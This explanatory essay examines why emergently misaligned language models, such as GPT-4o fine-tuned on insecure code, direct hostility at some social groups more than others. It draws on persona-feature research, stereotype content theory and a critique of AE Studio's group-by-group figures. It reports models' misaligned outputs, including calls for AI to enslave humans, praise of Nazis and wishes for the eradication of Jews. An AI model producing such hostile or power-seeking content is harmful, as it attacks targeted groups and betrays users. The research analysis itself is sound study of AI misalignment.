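# Why misaligned language models target some social groups far more than others

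## What misaligned models do and what needs explaining

Large language models generate text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic train them to act as helpful and harmless assistants, but that training sometimes fails or is later undone. A model is misaligned when its behaviour departs broadly from what its developers intended. This section concerns hostile answers, which disparage people or wish them harm. Misaligned models give such answers about some social groups more often than others. In one much-cited test, reported in Futurism's *This Machine Hates*, researchers gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o a little extra training on flawed computer code. The model then produced hateful answers about Jews roughly five times as often as about Black people.

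### How developers build an assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue from an enormous body of text, including books, news, code and arguments on web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that to continue a politician's speech or a forum quarrel well, a model needs some internal representation of the speaker, including the speaker's aims, temper and turns of phrase. They call these simulated speakers personas. A model that has learned from the open internet can continue the speech of bigots as well as that of nurses and physics teachers.

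Developers then train the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Safety training is the part that teaches the model to decline dangerous requests and avoid abuse.

Fine-tuning means further training on a much smaller and more specialised dataset, for instance to make a general model useful in radiology. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Maarten Buyl, a computer scientist at Ghent University, described the amounts of data used in initial training and fine-tuning as "many orders of magnitude apart". If a model begins to insult a group after fine-tuning on data that mentions no groups, it must have learned the material for the insult before fine-tuning.

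### Emergent misalignment

The central experiment dates from February 2025, and *Nature* published an extended account in January 2026. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security hole and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

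The fine-tuned GPT-4o behaved unexpectedly outside programming. The researchers asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored user might try. Some answers were ordinary, but in others it said that artificial intelligence should enslave humans, or recommended dangerous or criminal acts. To count the misaligned answers, the researchers used a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that scores other models' answers, and they discarded incoherent replies. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. With the later GPT-4.1, the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow bad task.

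Three control conditions narrow down the cause. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned one model on secure code and another to comply with harmful requests, a procedure known as jailbreaking. For the third, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it, for example for teaching purposes. None of these models showed similar misalignment. The third condition is the most informative because it changes only the apparent motive. Giving someone insecure code looks malicious when they are an unsuspecting beginner, but not when they asked for it to teach with. The researchers therefore suggest that the perceived intent behind the training answers causes the misalignment.

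The jailbreak comparison also suggests that emergent misalignment is more than a loss of safety training. Owain Evans, who supervised the study, noted in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the insecure-code model still refuses most harmful requests. The effect doesn't require prior safety training either. Betley and colleagues found it in a base model, which had only been pretrained, although they had to embed their questions in a coding task to get usable answers.

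The headline rates of misalignment vary with the questions, the model and the answer format. Quanta Magazine reported that the 20% rate fell to 5.9% on a larger set of questions. A referee in the peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* pointed out that models other than GPT-4o stayed at around 3% or less on the questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Asking for answers formatted as code raised the rate.

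A bigger difficulty for studying social groups is that one overall misalignment rate hides which behaviours changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and scored eight behaviours separately. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions, but discrimination rose by 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst rate attainable. A model can therefore pass the standard test and still have become more prejudiced. The benchmark pools its discrimination items, so this figure does not show which groups the increase affected. Susceptibility also varied widely between models. The two most recently released models changed least, though for one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning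 method had little effect because of the model's architecture.

Most of the malice in the original experiment was directed at humanity in general or at the user, rather than at a particular social group. Conspicuously, though, some answers praised Nazi ideology, and Evans described sympathy or admiration for the Nazis as "pretty common". Futurism reported that when the researchers asked the model whom it would invite to a dinner party, it named Adolf Hitler and Joseph Goebbels in flattering terms. Admiring Nazis is different from attacking Jews, but nothing in the 6,000 coding exercises points to Nazis either, so the model must have associated bad code with a particular kind of bad person.

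### The toxic persona

Evans's explanation is that a malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip a vulnerability into a beginner's program, so each training example nudges the model a little towards malice in general. The model could fit the training data by becoming malicious about code alone, but no example in the dataset discourages malice elsewhere, so the change spreads. Marks and colleagues similarly hold that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request. This also explains the teaching condition, since an instructor's helper who supplies flawed code on request need not be a bad character.

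Researchers at OpenAI looked for such a character inside the model. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a great many components called features. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity, and many respond to a recognisable kind of text. The researchers went through the following steps:

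- They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in several fields and on insecure code, and measured which of 2.1 million features became more active afterwards.
- They took the 1,000 strongest candidates and steered the model with each, which means adding that feature's direction to the model's internal activity while it produces an answer.
- They kept the ten features that most strongly raised or lowered the rate of misaligned answers.

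The most notable of the ten was one that Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Its activity alone separated misaligned models from aligned ones in every fine-tuning domain they compared. It also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the usual test still showed no misalignment at that level. It took only 120 examples of secure code to reduce misaligned answers almost to zero.

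This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the feature and the behaviour changed with it. It partly answers the *Nature* referee who had objected that bad answers in a minority of conversations could not show that models learn misaligned personas. But the toxic persona does not control every kind of misaligned behaviour. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm and satire, and they produce different faults. Steering with the toxic persona raised the number of illegal recommendations but not the number of factual errors. As Domingues and colleagues note, the cause of emergent misalignment remains contested, and rival accounts rest on different models and data.

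A change of persona could affect some social groups more than others because some characters hate particular groups. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a plain account of the same study, prints passages from internet text that most strongly activate the feature and labels their speakers a Nazi war criminal, a fictional villain and a misogynist. Text by and about Nazis consistently shows hatred of the same groups, and text by misogynists targets women. If fine-tuning on bad code makes a model's output more like the speech of such characters, the model could express their hatreds without further training on any group. This is an inference. The 44 questions that Wang and colleagues used as their main test cover matters such as health, unethical advice, power-seeking and opinions of humans in general, and do not compare one social group with another.

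The persona a model learns seems to influence which prejudices it expresses, even when the training data look harmless. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of measured, factually defensible answers, then asked it about unrelated topics. After training on 200 economics answers with a free-market slant, the model attributed the remaining disadvantages of Black Americans mainly to skills and preferences instead of discrimination. After training on 150 answers from a snobbish lover of classical music, it dismissed the identity of transgender people but leaned left on the environment. The economics model was willing to entertain race science in an academic tone but resisted conspiracy theories, whereas a model trained on false food-safety advice endorsed almost any claim that defied the mainstream. However, these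 findings are the researchers' own readings of selected answers, and they did not measure hostility toward each group separately.

### Three kinds of hostility and how to count them

Reports about prejudiced models often run together behaviours that need different tests.

*Hostility when asked about a group* occurs when a researcher names a group and the model gives a hostile answer. Graham and colleagues, for example, asked the model what it thinks of Black people. The researcher chooses the groups and can ask about each equally often, which makes comparison straightforward. But the test cannot show whether the model would have brought up the group by itself.

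Some models attack a group that nobody mentioned. The Week's *Grok brings to light wider AI antisemitism* quotes the computer scientist Ashiqur KhudaBukhsh, who described models that started from a quite different group and began attacking Jews within two or three steps.

*Quiet stereotyping.* A safety-trained model may routinely stereotype groups without insulting them. The Jerusalem Post described a study in which ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote short biographies for 252 Jewish and non-Jewish American names. The researchers removed the religious markers and had AI systems rate the characters. Those with Jewish names scored lower on traits related to warmth, meaning how well-meaning and trustworthy they seemed. Such bias can also affect decisions about people. In other research, which Science News covered in *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, models chose heavier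 punishments for speakers of that dialect. These findings show what associations a model has learned, but a model can stereotype a group as less warm without being disposed to harm it.

The targeting rate is the useful measure for the two open kinds of hostility. It is the share of a model's answers about a group, or of its unprompted choices of target, that a judge marks as hostile to that group. If the judge marks 50 of 100 answers about one group as hostile and 10 of 100 about another, the targeting rates are 50% and 10%, a ratio of five to one. Rates of 5% and 1% have the same ratio but describe a much less hostile model, so the ratio means little without the rates.

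In the version of the measure where a researcher asks about each group in turn, every group could in principle reach 100%. When the model instead picks one target at a time, a larger share for one group leaves a smaller share for the rest. A group could therefore dominate the model's unprompted choices yet look unremarkable when a researcher asks about it directly.

### The puzzle

Emergent misalignment explains why a polite model might become malicious, but not which groups it would target. If fine-tuning raised hostility towards every group by the same amount, groups that started out level would stay level, and a fivefold gap would not open between two of them. The toxic persona only partly explains the choice of targets. A model that talks like a Nazi should be hostile to Jews, but Nazis despised Black people too, and so do most of the racists whose writing ends up in pretraining text.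 A full explanation has to account for why some groups are targeted more than others, as well as why they are targeted at all.

There are four candidate explanations for why misaligned models target some groups far more than others. The first is based on the stereotype content model from social psychology, which holds that stereotypes vary mainly in warmth and competence. Misaligned models may reproduce the resentment that people feel towards groups they regard as competent but cold. The second is pretraining frequency. Models may most often target the groups named most often in their pretraining text, either overall or in hostile passages. The third is the conspiracy narrative, a story in which a hidden, powerful and coordinated group is to blame for many ills. A model that starts telling such a story may attack whichever group usually fills that role. The fourth is the design of the tests,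 since the choice of questions, groups and judge model may create or exaggerate the difference.

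## Envious and contemptuous prejudice in social psychology

According to the stereotype content model, antisemitism and anti-Black racism can differ in kind, because people may resent one group as a capable rival and look down on another. Social psychologists had long treated prejudice as simple antipathy that varies only in strength from group to group. If misaligned models have absorbed the difference in kind from human writing, it might explain the fivefold gap in their targeting of Jews and Black people.

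### Two dimensions and four emotions

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues start from the premise that people meeting strangers want to know whether the strangers mean well (warmth) and whether they can act on their intentions (competence).

Both judgements depend on a group's position in society. People tend to see a group as cold if they think it competes with them for resources or power, and as competent if it has high status, meaning prestigious jobs and economic success. Stereotypes can therefore change when a group's position does. Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2008), in *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception*, give the example of Chinese migrants to the United States. In the mid-nineteenth century, Americans saw the Chinese labourers who built the railways as not especially competent or trustworthy. In the twentieth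 century, they stereotyped Chinese migrants as entrepreneurs and technical experts who were almost too competent but still cold.

Each combination of warmth and competence goes with a typical emotion:

- People admire groups they see as warm and competent, such as the middle class.
- They pity groups they see as warm but incompetent, such as elderly people.
- They envy groups they see as competent but cold, such as the rich. This is envious prejudice.
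- They feel contempt for groups they see as both incompetent and cold, such as welfare recipients. This is contemptuous prejudice. Such groups have low status but still count as competitors, because others accuse them of living off shared resources.

Envious prejudice is easy to miss because it includes some respect. Fiske and colleagues point out that someone who calls Jews extraordinarily clever is at least as likely to be expressing a dangerous prejudice as to be free of one. Cleverness makes a group seem more threatening to people who believe it means harm.

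### Where Jews, Black people and other groups fell

The 2002 paper rests mainly on surveys in which Americans rated groups from 1 to 5 on traits such as "intelligent" and "sincere". In the first, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups. In the second, 148 students each rated about half of 25 groups. The researchers used groups that pilot participants had named, so that they could not be accused of choosing groups to suit the theory. They asked participants how American society views each group and told them to leave their own beliefs aside. This suits a comparison with language models, since pretraining text also contains widely shared stereotypes. The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method, to put groups with similar ratings together.

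As predicted, groups in the second survey that seemed to have higher status also tended to seem more competent, and groups that seemed more competitive tended to seem colder. The correlation between status and competence was 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the correlation between competition and warmth was −0.64. Shorter surveys of five further samples, ranging from Colorado students to Florida retirees, gave similar results for a handful of groups.

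The table shows where the groups most relevant to misaligned models fell in the two main surveys by Fiske and colleagues. A dash means the group was not on the list.

| Group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | competent, cold | competent, cold |
| Asian people | competent, cold | competent, cold |
| Rich people | competent, cold | competent, cold |
| Homeless people | – | incompetent, cold |
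| Welfare recipients | incompetent, cold | incompetent, cold |
| Black people in general | – | middle on both |
| Black professionals | competent, cold | – |
| Poor Black people | incompetent, cold | – |
| Hispanic people | incompetent, cold (students); middle (other adults) | middle on both |
| Migrant workers | middle (students); incompetent, cold (other adults) | – |

These surveys support the common view that antisemitism involves envy, but not the accompanying view that racism against Black people involves contempt. Participants placed Black people in the middle of both scales, together with Muslims, gay men and blue-collar workers. A preliminary study had given the same result, and the researchers suspected that it was an average of two opposite stereotypes, so in the first survey they asked about Black professionals and poor Black people separately. Black professionals were in the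 same cluster as Jews, while poor Black people were in the same cluster as poor White people and welfare recipients, so class rather than race determined the cluster. In mid-twentieth-century American research, people saw Black Americans as warm but incompetent, a combination that the theory associates with pity.

Immigrants have no fixed place either. Neither survey included immigrants as a general category, and the nearest categories, migrant workers and Hispanic people, fell into different clusters depending on who answered. Cuddy and colleagues cite separate research in which people rated undocumented migrants low on both warmth and competence.

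"Cold" is a relative label here. In the second survey, the cluster that included Jews scored 3.23 for warmth, slightly above the middle of the scale. The cluster that included Black people scored 3.14, and the difference was not statistically significant. Homeless people, poor people and welfare recipients scored far lower, at 2.42. The clusters that included Jews and Black people differed in competence, scoring 4.29 and 3.16 respectively.

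The emotions show the same pattern. In a further study, 55 students reported what feelings each group arouses. Envy averaged 2.58 for the cluster with Jews and 1.26 for the cluster with Black people. But the two clusters scored almost the same, 1.76 and 1.82, on the contempt scale, which also covered anger, hatred and resentment. These are cluster averages, so they could hide differences between Jews and other groups in the same cluster, such as professionals. Still, nothing in them suggests that Americans in ordinary times thought of Jews as the more hated group.

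### From stereotypes to attacks

Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, in *The BIAS Map* (2007), extended the theory from feelings to behaviour. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". They distinguish active harm, such as harassment or physical attack, from passive harm, such as exclusion or neglect. They predict that people will actively harm groups they see as low in warmth, because they feel an urgent need to respond to anyone they believe means them ill. Groups seen as low in competence should suffer passive harm, because they seem to have nothing to offer and are easy to ignore.

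A despised group should therefore suffer both attack and neglect. The predicted treatment of an envied group is more mixed. People may attack it, but they also cooperate with it when that is convenient, for instance by shopping at its members' businesses. So the map alone does not predict more attacks on envied groups than on despised ones. It arguably predicts fewer, since the despised groups in the 2002 survey scored lower on warmth.

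The data in the 2008 chapter by Cuddy and colleagues show the same pattern. In a representative telephone survey, 571 American adults described how Americans perceive and treat 20 groups. Across the groups, warmth had a correlation of −0.55 with active harm, while competence had a weak and non-significant one. Contempt correlated with active harm at 0.93, and envy at a non-significant 0.22. The researchers also ran an experiment in which students read about a fictitious immigrant group. Students expected more attacks on the group when the description made it sound cold, whether or not it also sounded competent.

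Envy had a small but significant link with active harm when the researchers analysed individual answers instead of group averages. To find out how the link works, they ran a smaller study that also measured anger and fear, and anger statistically accounted for the whole link between envy and attack. Envy without anger may lead to nothing worse than grudging cooperation, so the theory needs to explain what makes people angry with a group they envy.

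### Glick's account of scapegoating

Peter Glick's answer is social crisis. He developed it in a chapter on the persecution of the Jews, *Sacrificial lambs dressed in wolves' clothing* (2002), and it later became part of the BIAS map. The argument runs as follows:

1. A war, depression or other disaster causes widespread suffering, and people look for someone to blame.
2. To be a believable culprit, a group must seem both willing and able to cause the disaster.
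3. People think that cold groups are willing to do harm, but they think that only competent groups are able to do it on such a scale. Nobody can easily believe that homeless people engineered a stock market crash.
4. Envied groups are the only ones that seem both cold and competent, so they get the blame. Attacking them then looks like self-defence, and this can justify extreme violence, including genocide.

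Being seen as competent protects a group from neglect in normal times but makes it a target in a crisis. This predicts more hostility towards Jews than towards Black or homeless people.

Cuddy and colleagues illustrate envious prejudice with two genocides. The Nazis portrayed Jews as powerful manipulators who had caused Germany's defeat in the First World War and the economic crisis that followed. In Rwanda, people blamed economic problems on the Tutsi, a high-status minority. In both cases the accusations were about power, as the theory requires.

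These two cases are weak evidence, however, because the researchers picked them to illustrate the theory. A proper test would also count the crises in which an envied minority came to no harm, and the mass killings whose victims nobody envied. The Nazis also murdered disabled people, whom the theory classes as pitied, and Roma, whom they did not accuse of controlling world finance. The European enslavement of Africans was also extreme violence without envy. Fiske and colleagues acknowledge this contrast with the Holocaust. In their view, Europeans saw Africans as a low-status people they could safely exploit, while many Germans saw Jews as an enemy they had to destroy. Read this way, Glick's account explains why persecutors set out to eliminate a group as a dangerous enemy, but not which groups suffer most overall.

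Antisemitic stereotypes have also expressed contempt. *The Role of Envy in Anti-Semitism*, a dissertation that reviews this research (Duarte, 2015), notes that the psychologist Gordon Allport found Europeans associating Jews with lechery, filth and violence as well as with money and power. American surveys may therefore oversimplify the antisemitism in a language model's pretraining text, which includes a good deal of European history.

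CEPPA's *The dirty politics of scapegoating* reverses Glick's account, arguing that people choose scapegoats who are too weak to hit back. On this view, the rich make poor scapegoats because they can retaliate, so angry people turn on someone safer. The two accounts are compatible if a scapegoat must seem strong enough to have caused the crisis but be weak enough to attack. German Jews, for example, were a small minority whom the state could attack with little risk, yet propaganda presented them as immensely powerful. This combined account would predict that rich people suffer less than Jews, even though both groups belong to the envied cluster.

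A crisis could also increase hostility even if nobody believes the victims caused it. *Scapegoating During Crises* describes a "social amplifier", an idea from earlier work by Bursztyn and colleagues. When jobs are scarce, some people turn against minorities out of real fear for their livelihoods. Committed xenophobes can then voice their hostility with less social disapproval, because listeners may attribute it to economic worry. This could happen to any minority that people already dislike, whether or not they see it as competent. A rise in antisemitism during a depression is therefore consistent with Glick's account, but the social amplifier could also explain it.

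### Experiments on envy and antisemitism

Experiments, unlike historical cases, can change one factor while holding the rest constant. Duarte tested whether reminders of Jewish success cause envy, and whether that envy leads people to accept antisemitic stereotypes. He recruited American adults online and had one group read about Jewish Nobel prizes, incomes and intelligence scores, another about the branches of Judaism, and a third about the prosperity of the United States. Participants then ranked five ethnic groups by how well various stereotypes fitted them.

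Duarte distinguished two kinds of stereotype. "Undercutting" stereotypes attribute a group's success to unfair advantages, such as excessive power in business. "Offsetting" stereotypes counterbalance the success with an unrelated fault, such as an irritating personality. If antisemitism protects people's self-esteem from an unwelcome comparison, reading about Jewish achievements should increase both kinds of stereotype.

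The results were mostly negative. Among the 163 participants in these three conditions, those who read about Jewish achievements rated undercutting stereotypes 3.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.65 for those who read about Judaism. The three conditions did not differ significantly overall (p = 0.19), and the difference between these two groups only approached significance (p = 0.07). Endorsement of offsetting stereotypes did not increase. The achievement text produced slightly more envy than the text on Judaism, but people who reported more envy were no more likely to endorse either kind of stereotype. The dissertation's abstract overstates the evidence by reporting greater endorsement of undercutting stereotypes.

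Another result counts against envy as the sole explanation of antisemitism. A fourth set of participants read a nearly identical text that credited the achievements to Asian people. They reported more envy than those who read about Jews (averages of about 1.9 and 1.5 out of 5), although Duarte did not test this difference. If envy were enough to produce hostility on the scale of antisemitism, Asian Americans should face at least as much hostility as Jews do.

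These findings do not refute Glick. The sample was small, few participants admitted to any envy, and, as Duarte observes, pride may stop people from reporting it. More importantly, the experiment tested whether success leads to envy, and envy to prejudice, in the absence of a crisis. The BIAS map predicts only a weak effect under those conditions.

Duarte also reviews experiments in which threats unrelated to Jewish success increased antisemitism. Fein and Spencer (1997) gave some participants discouraging feedback about themselves and then asked them to assess a job candidate. These participants rated the candidate less favourably if she seemed Jewish than if she seemed Italian, and doing so restored their self-esteem. In experiments by Cohen and colleagues (2009), reminders of death increased antisemitic attitudes, especially when participants believed that the researchers could detect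 their true opinions. People under threat seem to become more hostile to Jews, as Glick would expect, but neither study shows that they do so because they think Jews are capable of causing the threat.

*New psychological model explains why antisemitism emerges* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Hadar and colleagues asked 1,765 adults in six countries how much power they thought Jews had over world affairs and financial markets. Participants who thought Jews had too much power also felt more threatened by them and held more antisemitic views. This was true both of people who favoured social hierarchies, who saw Jews as a danger to their own group's dominance, and of people who opposed hierarchies, who saw Jews as an obstacle to equality.

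The researchers asked the same questions about Asian people. Participants saw Asian people as less powerful and less malicious than Jews, and perceived power explained much less of the prejudice against them. The survey cannot establish cause, since people who already dislike Jews may exaggerate their power. But it suggests that the envied cluster combines groups seen as successful in school and work with groups believed to secretly control governments. The belief in secret control comes from conspiracy narratives, which are a rival explanation.

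### Objections to the two dimensions

Some psychologists doubt that warmth is a single dimension. Leach, Ellemers and Barreto (2007) separated morality (traits such as honesty) from sociability (traits such as friendliness), and found that people care more about morality than about sociability or competence when they evaluate their own groups. The distinction matters because antisemitic stereotypes portray Jews as dishonest and scheming more than as unfriendly. The warmth scale in the second 2002 survey averaged "friendly" and "good-natured" with "trustworthy" and "sincere", so a stereotype of Jews as sociable but untrustworthy could have produced their middling score of 3.23.

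Cuddy and colleagues reply that the moral traits other researchers use overlap entirely with their concept of warmth, which includes trustworthiness. They cite a study by Abele and Wojciszke in which participants rated 300 traits on several proposed dimensions. Two factors accounted for almost 90% of the variation, and morality fell under the same factor as warm, communal traits. Duarte's data on Jews offer some support. In his analysis of how participants ranked Jews, coldness grouped with a willingness to use shady practices, while most items about power formed a separate factor. The reply is persuasive about traits in general, but a researcher studying hostility towards Jews would still do well to score honesty and friendliness separately.

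Koch and colleagues (2016) raise a more basic objection, that participants in the original surveys had to describe groups in terms of warmth and competence because the questionnaires offered little else. Koch's team instead had people judge how similar groups were and worked out which dimensions they had used. The most important was agency, or socioeconomic success, which resembles competence. The next was whether a group's beliefs seemed conservative or progressive. Warmth did not appear as a dimension of its own. On this account, a misaligned language model that speaks like a far-right extremist might attack groups it associates with progressive beliefs, whatever their wealth or competence.

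Koch's findings weaken the claim that warmth is universal and fundamental. Fiske and colleagues had already conceded that other dimensions were possible, and their own ratings varied more in competence than in warmth. But the dimension people notice first when they sort groups may not be the one that makes them hostile, so Koch's findings don't undermine the experiment with fictitious immigrants, in which changing how warm a group sounded changed the attacks that students expected.

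The division into envy and contempt may also fail to cover physical danger. Cottrell and Neuberg, whose work Cuddy and colleagues discuss, found that people see different groups as threatening different things, such as health or property, and so feel different emotions toward them. Stereotypes of Black Americans as criminals fit this approach better than they fit envy or contempt. Fiske and colleagues suggest that people apply such stereotypes mainly to subtypes, such as criminal or militant Black people. A misaligned model with this stereotype might be very hostile to Black people in answers about crime, even if Black people in general receive a middling rating.

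### What the theory predicts for a language model

The explanation requires only that a language model reproduce the pattern of hostility in its pretraining text. The model does not need to feel envy or suffer economic hardship. Whether models have learned these stereotypes is a separate question that researchers can test. If they have, the theory makes the following predictions.

*Warmth alone should not produce the gap between Jews and Black people.* If targeting depends on low warmth, as in the BIAS map, homeless people and welfare recipients should have the highest rates. Jews, Asian people, rich people and Black people should have similar rates, because their clusters had similar warmth scores. Explaining the fivefold gap by envy of Jews and contempt for Black people also requires Glick's account.

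If Glick's account is right, misaligned models should target Jews at a higher rate than Black or homeless people when a question concerns a crisis or asks who is responsible for society's problems. The gap should shrink when the question gives the model nothing to blame anyone for. It may not disappear, because a model that talks like a Nazi can bring up a national emergency even if the user doesn't mention one.

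If a model reproduces both envious and contemptuous prejudice, its accusations should differ between groups, as well as its rates of hostile answers. Hostile answers about envied groups should focus on control, cheating and hidden plans, and present attacks as self-defence. Hostile answers about despised groups should express disgust or call those groups a burden. If a model uses the same insults for every group, it is probably not reproducing two distinct forms of prejudice.

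*Changing a group's status should change the kind of hostility the model shows toward it.* The model's answers about Black professionals should resemble its answers about Jews, and its answers about poor Black people should resemble its answers about welfare recipients. If the model treats Black professionals and poor Black people alike, it is responding to race, and the theory's account of class does not apply to models as it does to people.

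*Other envied groups should be targets too.* This is the riskiest prediction. Asian people and rich people fell into the same cluster as Jews in both main surveys, so models should also target them clearly more often than Black people when blame is involved. The rates may still be lower than for Jews, because Hadar's participants saw Asian people as less powerful and less malicious, and rich people may be too secure to make good scapegoats. But if only Jews are targeted at a high rate, and Asian people are attacked no more often than Black people, then being seen as competent and cold cannot be the main reason Jews are targeted.

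## The fine-tuning experiment that counted hostility by group

The fivefold gap between hostility toward Jews and hostility toward Black people comes from one experiment at AE Studio, a technology consultancy that also researches AI alignment. Cameron Berg, its research director, and Judd Rosenblatt, its chief executive, described the results in a Wall Street Journal opinion piece in June 2025, which MindBlog reprinted in *The Monster Inside ChatGPT* (2025). The company also set up a website, Systemic Misalignment, about the project.

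### What AE Studio did

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, as Betley and colleagues had done. The flaws included weak passwords and open access to sensitive files, according to *The Antisemitic Singularity* in the Jewish Review of Books. Berg and Rosenblatt say the fine-tuning took twenty minutes and $10 of credits on OpenAI's platform. They mention only "a few examples", so it is hard to tell how closely their training matched the original, which used 6,000.

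They then asked the model more than 10,000 open-ended questions about the futures it preferred for various groups of people. The unmodified GPT-4o gave only positive answers. The fine-tuned model was sometimes helpful and sometimes refused to engage, but it also wished for the eradication of Jews in one answer and of white people in another. A third answer described a world in which people blame Jews for financial crises and mobs burn their businesses.

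Questions about a group's future have to name the group, so the experiment measured how hostile the model was when asked about a group, not which groups it would target without being asked about them. Berg and Rosenblatt describe the model's violent fantasies as "unprompted", which is fair in the sense that they call their questions neutral.

### The published figures

The table lists every result by social group in the opinion piece, with the wording that MindBlog reproduces.

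| Group | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jews | "extremely hostile content" | more than any other group, and nearly five times the figure for Black people |
| White people | "concerning outputs" | highest volume of any group |
| Arabs | "hostile content" | 10% |
| Muslims | "hostile content" | 7% |
| Black people | "spoke negatively"; "hateful statements" | under 5% for hateful statements |
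| Hispanic people, Buddhists, Christians | "hateful statements" | under 5% each |

Berg and Rosenblatt give no percentage for Jews or for white people, the two groups at the top. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a report by Julia Senkfor of the American Security Fund, adds Asian people to the list of groups tested but gives no result for them. This is a serious gap, because the rate for Asian people would test the stereotype content model's riskiest prediction.

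The opinion piece also leaves out the exact wording of the questions, the number of answers per group, the definition of hostility, any statistical test, and whether people or a judge model scored the answers. The press coverage doesn't include these details either. The project's website may, since *The monster behind the LLM* (2025), a blog post about the site, describes it as a well-documented open-source project whose results others could replicate. But most people know the ratio from the opinion piece or from articles that repeat it, and they can't check it from those sources.

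The closest thing to a claim of statistical significance comes second-hand, from The Yeshiva World's *AI vs. Jews*. According to the article, Senkfor's report found that GPT-4o produced "significantly higher severely harmful outputs" about Jews than about any other group tested, apparently in AE Studio's experiment. The article doesn't name a statistical test, so "significantly" may only mean that the difference was large. It also doesn't mention that the researchers had fine-tuned the model, so readers could think that ordinary GPT-4o behaves this way.

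### What the ratio compares

The published ratio compares "extremely hostile" content about Jews with answers in which the model "spoke negatively" about Black people. These measures are different because an answer could be negative about a group, for example by calling its members unreliable, without being extremely hostile.

If the researchers really compared the two, they probably understated the gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives 1,000 answers about each group:

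- Of the answers about Jews, 200 are negative, and 150 of those are extremely hostile.
- Of the answers about Black people, 30 are negative, and 10 of those are extremely hostile.

Comparing 150 with 30 gives a ratio of five, but that comparison uses a different measure on each side. Counting only extremely hostile answers on both sides gives a ratio of 15, and counting all negative answers gives almost seven. As long as every extremely hostile answer also counts as negative, using the same measure on both sides cannot give a smaller ratio than mixing the two measures.

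A more likely explanation is that Berg and Rosenblatt counted the same thing for both groups and varied their wording for a newspaper audience. If all their figures use this one measure, those figures narrow down the rates for both groups. The model made hateful statements in less than 5% of its answers about Black people, so the rate for Jews, which was five times as high, must be below 25%. The rate for Jews was also above the 10% for Arabs, so the rate for Black people must be between 2% and 5%.

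The difference is large, but even at the top of the range, three-quarters of the answers about Jews were not hostile. The Jerusalem Post therefore exaggerated when it described a model "constantly outputting" severe antisemitism.

The ratio could also mislead if it compares numbers of hostile answers instead of rates. Berg and Rosenblatt write that the model was hostile to Jews nearly five times "as often", and that questions about white people produced the highest "volume" of concerning answers. If they had asked 2,000 questions about Jews and 1,000 about Black people, 200 hostile answers about Jews and 40 about Black people would look like a fivefold gap, but the rates would be 10% and 4%, a ratio of only 2.5. Asking the same number of questions about each group would remove this problem, but Berg and Rosenblatt do not say in the opinion piece whether the researchers did so.

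The "concerning" answers about white people ranged from hatred of them to white-supremacist fantasies. White-supremacist answers are misaligned, but they are hostile to other groups, so only the anti-white answers should count toward a targeting rate for white people. Without separate figures for the two kinds, we can't tell whether white people would rank close to Jews or far below them.

### How far chance could explain the ranking

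Berg and Rosenblatt write that the patterns were consistent "across thousands of trials". With that many answers, chance alone is unlikely to have produced the main gap. If the researchers collected 1,000 independent answers about each group, the eight-point gap between 10% and 2% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points. The three-point difference between Arabs and Muslims would be less certain, with a margin of about 2.4 points.

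This calculation covers only the randomness in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. The 10,000 questions may have been a few sentences repeated many times with different group names inserted. The estimate would then be precise for those sentences, but other wordings could still put the groups in a different order. The opinion piece also describes a single fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning involves some randomness, for instance in the order of the training examples, so a second model trained on the same code might have produced a different ranking. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune several copies and compare their rankings.

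AE Studio also has an interest in how people interpret the results. It says on its website that it works for clients in AI alignment, puts its consulting profits into alignment research and has met members of Congress and the National Security Council. It argues that current safety training is superficial, and Berg and Rosenblatt end their article by calling for new alignment methods. This doesn't make their figures wrong, but it is a reason to want the full data and an independent replication before relying on a ratio from an opinion piece.

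A May 2026 replication of emergent misalignment covered twelve openly available models and criticised the practice of evaluating them on just eight questions. AE Studio's experiment avoids that weakness only if its thousands of questions differed in substance. A study at the 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) produced emergent misalignment without fine-tuning, by putting examples of narrow bad behaviour in the prompt. Betley and colleagues had tried this and found no such effect. The ACL study makes it more plausible that a misaligned model's hostility draws on something the model had already learned, because prompting doesn't change its internal settings.

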